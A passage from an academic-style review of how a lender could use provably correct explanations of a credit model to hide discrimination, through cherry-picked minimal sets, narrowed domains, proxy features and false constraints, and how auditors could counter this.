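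Researchers could test whether minimal sets do better by repeating the *XAudit* experiments on random forests trained with credit data. An auditing program would look for dependence on sex using decisions alone, decisions with one minimal set each, or decisions with complete reasons. A verifier would supply the correct answers. They would count the queries the program needed to find the first biased pair and measure how much of the affected population it had identified after 100 queries.

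On the Adult trees, paths cut the average number of queries more than tenfold. If complete reasons did the same for forests, a regulator that could only query a model would have good grounds to demand them. If one minimal set per decision helped no more than the decision alone, a lender's usual explanation would do little to help detect discrimination. Complete reasons would be useful to a regulator that holds the model only if they located the bias faster than repeated calls to a verifier.

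## Whether a guaranteed explanation can still mislead

A lender could send only true explanations and still give an auditor a false picture of its model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named the practice of promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. Most research on fairwashing concerns explanations that misdescribe the model. A provably sufficient explanation cannot misdescribe the model if the proof is sound and the lender uses the model it claims to use, but the lender can still choose which true statement to make.

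### Fairwashing with heuristic methods

One way to fairwash a model is to publish a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one. Using data on income and reoffending, Aïvodji and colleagues found lists of rules that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but were considerably less unfair. In the lender example, the simpler rule I AND D could be such a surrogate. It does not use group membership and differs from the real rule only for (1,0,1), so an auditor who accepted 87.5% agreement would miss the discrimination.

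LIME and SHAP have a similar weakness. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that both tools can give harmless-looking explanations of extremely biased models. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications and argue that the problem is general. They write that any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will give identical explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. The two models agree on every input the method tries but differ on real customers. An audit based on such explanations can therefore uncover unfairness but can never certify that a model is fair.

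This argument applies only when the method leaves some inputs untested. It would not apply to the lender's model, because an auditor could test all eight kinds of applicant. But LIME, SHAP and Anchors have to rely on samples when a model has many features.

Researchers can make the samples harder to exploit. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected hidden bias substantially better than either tool alone. But a better sample still leaves inputs untested. Popoola and Sheppard suggest, among other remedies, audits that inspect the model's weights directly, and a verifier works from those weights.

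### What a proof rules out

Suppose a model behaves differently on one input in 10,000. A method that draws 1,000 inputs at random has about a 90% chance of missing all the unusual ones. A verifier cannot miss them, because it has to account for every input in the domain before it can certify a set as sufficient.

This severely limits what a dishonest lender can hide. Bassan and Katz proved that if changing P alone would reverse a decision, and the domain lets P vary, then every sufficient set for that decision contains P. A set without P would also cover the changed input, which gets a different decision. The lender cannot avoid this by dropping features in a different order or adding harmless ones. It could tell applicant (1,0,1) that {I, P} or {I, D, P} guaranteed her loan, but both sets include membership.

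La Malfa and colleagues used this fact to look for bias in models that classify film reviews. They searched for a sufficient set of words that excluded proper names, such as those of actors and directors. For some reviews no such set existed, which proved that the label depended on the names. A lender could run the same kind of search to keep membership out of its letters, but for (1,0,1) no sufficient set without membership exists.

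A lender that discriminates therefore has to reveal the discrimination to every customer whose loan decision depends directly on a protected feature, but it has more freedom in how it explains its decisions to everyone else.

### Choosing among true explanations

The lender can tell the approved applicant (1,1,1) about {I, D} and never mention {I, P}. Either set guarantees her loan, but only {I, P} would prove to an auditor that the model is biased.

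The choice can be wider in a realistic model. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that approves anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who qualifies in all three ways has three minimal sets. If she hears only about her age and the purpose of her loan, she cannot tell that her credit score alone would have been enough.

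A lender that has to justify which explanation it gives can choose a rule after seeing the possible explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 whose loan application fails. She would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man, or if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. A lender that prefers the fewest changes has to give her the first explanation. If it prefers the smallest total change on a common scale, it has to give her the second, which totals 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both rules are reasonable, so the lender can check which one hides the role of gender before it announces a policy.

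The paper's experiments suggest that an auditor would struggle to notice cherry-picking, because the quality of valid explanations often varied more for ordinary reasons than it did from cherry-picking. The paper recommends standardising the procedure and making it reproducible, rather than relying on catching cherry-picking later.

The same trick works with sufficient sets. Since {I, D} and {I, P} are equally short, a lender could announce that it breaks ties in favour of features the applicant can change. This rule sounds considerate, but it also keeps membership out of her letter.

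An auditor could require the lender to try dropping protected features last. For (1,1,1), this always produces {I, P} and takes no extra computing. But it can fail for other models. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both membership and savings, or both high income and low debt, and an applicant has all four. Her minimal sets are {membership, savings} and {income, debt}. If the lender tries dropping savings first, it can, because income and debt still guarantee the loan. It must then keep income and debt, and it can drop membership. With a random order, membership appears in the explanation half of the time. Trying to drop membership last, with the others in random order, raises this only to two thirds.

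A lender that had to disclose every minimal set, or the complete reason that combines them, could not choose which set to show. But some random forest decisions have hundreds of minimal sets, and full disclosure also reveals more about a model that the lender may regard as a trade secret.

A shorter alternative is to list every feature that appears in at least one minimal set. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) calls such a feature "relevant", and calls it "necessary" if it appears in every minimal set. For (1,1,1), income is necessary, while debt and membership are only relevant. A verifier can check whether membership is necessary with one query, which asks whether the decision could change if only membership varied. Checking whether it is relevant can require searching through many sets. The list does not show which features work together, but an auditor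 who finds a protected feature on it knows that the model is biased.

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes a score for each feature, equal to the share of a decision's minimal sets that contain it, and calls this an "unbiased" measure of influence. For (1,1,1), the score is 100% for income and 50% each for debt and membership. But a lender could lower the score for membership by dividing debt into nine features, such as low card debt and low car debt, and accepting any one of them. For an applicant who had all nine, only one of the ten minimal sets would include membership, so its score would be 10%. An auditor should therefore check whether a protected feature's score is above zero and give little weight to its rank.

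### Choosing the domain

The lender has even more freedom if it can choose the domain. If the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 1, a feature coded 0 or 1, such as membership, cannot change, and the verifier will certify that membership is irrelevant to every decision. Such a limit can look reasonable because it still allows large changes in other features. If the lender scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and incomes range from €0 to €200,000, a limit of 0.1 covers an income change of €20,000.

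The table gives the minimal sets for three applicants under the lender's usual rule. In the third column, income and debt can take either value but membership cannot change. In the last column, the lender has excluded applicants like (1,0,0) from the domain by declaring that they do not exist.

| Applicant (I, D, P) | All combinations allowed | Membership cannot change | (1,0,0) declared impossible |
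|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), approved | {I, D} and {I, P} | {I} | {I} |
| (1,0,1), approved | {I, P} | {I} | {I} |
| (1,0,0), refused | {D, P} | {D} | not covered |

When membership cannot change, the lender can prove to applicant (1,0,1) that her high income guaranteed the loan. It can also prove to applicant (1,0,0) that her high debt guaranteed the refusal, although a member with the same income and debt would have been approved. A cryptographic commitment would not prevent the lender from giving both explanations, because both proofs are valid for the model it actually uses.

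The auditor can fix this by setting the domain and letting protected features take all their possible values. For a single yes/no feature, this adds little computation, since the verifier can run each query once for each value. It takes more computation when there are several protected features, or one with many values, such as nationality. Letting unprotected features vary widely is a greater burden, because it makes queries harder and explanations longer.

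The right domain is less obvious for text. La Malfa and colleagues define bias relative to the replacements they allow for each word. They allowed each word's 27 nearest neighbours in one example of bias and 375 in another. If the neighbours of a director's name included no other names, the test could miss a model's dependence on who directed the film. But if the domain is too large, the explanation may have to include the whole review. Somebody has to choose the number of neighbours, and an auditor has less reason than the provider to choose one that hides the bias.

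### Proxy features

Even with a suitable domain, a proof treats a postcode like any other value. Suppose everyone in one district belongs to the favoured group and nobody elsewhere does. The lender replaces group membership in its rule with residence in that district, N, so the rule becomes I AND (D OR N). Every real applicant gets the same decision as before. But a high earner with high debt who lives in the district now has the minimal set {I, N}, which contains no protected feature.

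*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* proves that this problem arises whenever a proxy of this kind exists. In every such case, one can construct two models that treat all real people identically, even though only one of them is biased under Darwiche and Hirth's test.

The paper counts an explanation as proxy discrimination if it omits the protected feature but all the real people it covers have the same value for that feature. Its example is Yahya, a man whom a model based on the German credit data rates as a good risk. The explanation for his rating lists his age, savings, marital status, the length of his last credit and the purpose of the loan, but not his gender. Yahya is single and borrowing for a car, and the dataset contains no single women who borrowed for a car, so the real people the explanation covers are all men.

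This definition catches some proxies that the original test misses, but it is fragile. Yahya's explanation would pass if a single woman had borrowed for a car. A long explanation can also fail by chance. If only three people fit it and the population is half female, there is a one in four chance that all three are the same sex. The definition also misses proxies that are very informative but not conclusive. If 90% of the people in the district belonged to the favoured group, {I, N} would pass.

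An auditor could measure the association instead. Suppose {I, N} covers 500 customers, of whom 450 (90%) belong to the favoured group, compared with 40% of all customers. That difference would be a good reason to ask why the model uses the district. But the auditor would need to know who belongs to the group, which lenders often do not record. Someone would also have to decide whether the district has a legitimate use, such as predicting the value of a house, because a proof about the model can't show this.

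Heuristic methods do not solve this problem either. Popoola and Sheppard explain that SHAP divides credit between a protected feature and its proxies, which can make discrimination look like the effect of neutral factors.

### Impossible applicants

If the domain includes people who cannot exist, the explanation can include extra features that matter for no real person, such as maternity leave in the training course example.

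*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) describes two further effects. Some explanations become redundant, such as one that applies to pregnant women when another already applies to all women. The number of explanations can also grow exponentially, which makes it harder to disclose them all.

The obvious remedy is to exclude applicants who could not exist from the domain, but *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the rules for doing so are mostly unknown and have to be inferred. This gives a dishonest lender another way to mislead. Suppose it falsely states that nobody outside the favoured group has both high income and high debt, which excludes the applicant (1,0,0). As the last column of the table shows, {I} is then the only minimal set for (1,1,1) and (1,0,1). It is also the only one for (1,1,0). The false rule has removed group membership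 from the explanation of every approval, yet every proof is still valid over the domain the lender stated. Membership remains only in {D, P}, one of the two minimal sets for the refused applicant (0,0,0), and the lender can give her the other one, {I}.

The same thing could happen by mistake. If one person in 1,000 is like (1,0,0), a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no such person. A program that looks for rules in that sample could then infer that such people do not exist.

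Yu and colleagues' procedure would help here, because it lists the rules that each proof relies on. An auditor could compare those rules with independent records, and a single real person who broke a rule would refute it. This check requires good data about rare kinds of people. Without such data, an auditor looking for discrimination would probably be safer keeping the larger domain, despite the longer explanations and some false alarms.

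### Testing explanations on deceptive models

Biradar and colleagues ran the closest available experiment. They built models designed to base most of their decisions on race or gender without LIME or SHAP revealing it. They found all the minimal sufficient sets for each decision and used them to score each feature in three ways. The first score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains the feature. The second is the number of minimal sets that contain it, and the third also counts these sets but gives more weight to smaller ones.

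The table shows how often the protected feature ranked first, averaged over ten versions of each dataset. The two counting scores gave the same averages.

| Dataset and protected feature | Tool the model was built to fool | That tool | Smallest-set score | Counting scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | LIME | 0% | 91% | 83% |
| COMPAS, race | SHAP | 24% | 93% | 84% |
| German credit, gender | LIME | 0% | 60% | 53% |
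| German credit, gender | SHAP | 2% | 25% | 18% |

On the COMPAS data, the scores based on minimal sets did far better than the tools the models were built to fool. But ties count as first place, and with the smallest-set score, two invented features unrelated to race also ranked first for at least about 60% of defendants. An auditor could therefore see that race mattered but often couldn't tell that it mattered most.

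The German credit results are much weaker than they appear in the paper's main text. Biradar and colleagues report there that gender ranked first in at least 87% of cases, but this figure comes from a single version of the data. Over ten versions, the averages were far lower, and the results varied greatly between versions.

However, a low figure does not mean that the minimal sets missed a biased decision. If changing gender alone would reverse a decision, then gender is in every minimal set, and no other feature can score higher on any of the three measures. So whenever gender did not rank first, changing it alone would not have reversed the decision. In the last row of the table, changing gender alone would therefore have reversed at most 18% of decisions on average. The models built to discriminate apparently did so less often than Biradar and colleagues intended.

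Finding all the minimal sets was practical for these small models. All the experiments together took about 24 hours on a laptop.

But Biradar and colleagues always used every minimal set, so they did not test what happens when a dishonest provider picks just one. Nobody appears to have published such a test as of late 2026. So the claim that a single guaranteed explanation resists manipulation better than a heuristic one is based on logic.

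To test it, one team could build 100 lending models, make half of them discriminate, and try to hide it. A second team would audit each model using explanations of 100 randomly chosen decisions. In some trials, the first team would choose both the domain and the minimal set. In others, the auditors would fix the domain, or would also receive a list of every relevant feature. For comparison, the auditors would examine the same models with Anchors and with the combinations of LIME and SHAP that Chauhan and colleagues recommend. A complete verifier would establish which models discriminate. The main results would be how many discriminatory models the auditors caught and how many fair ones they wrongly flagged.

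Part of the experiment's outcome follows from logic alone. If the auditors fix the domain but the lender picks the set of features, the lender has to reveal a protected feature only when the decision depends directly on it. If 2% of decisions depend on it this way, a sample of 100 explanations has a 13% chance of including none of them. If 0.1% do, the chance is 90%. The experiment would show how rare a skilled team can make such decisions while still discriminating on a scale that matters.

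A regulator could reasonably accept one short explanation per customer and concentrate on fixing the domain if the sets the lender picked helped auditors catch nearly as many models as full lists of relevant features did. If those sets worked no better than Anchors rules, a regulator that expected dishonesty would have to choose the sets itself or demand the full lists.
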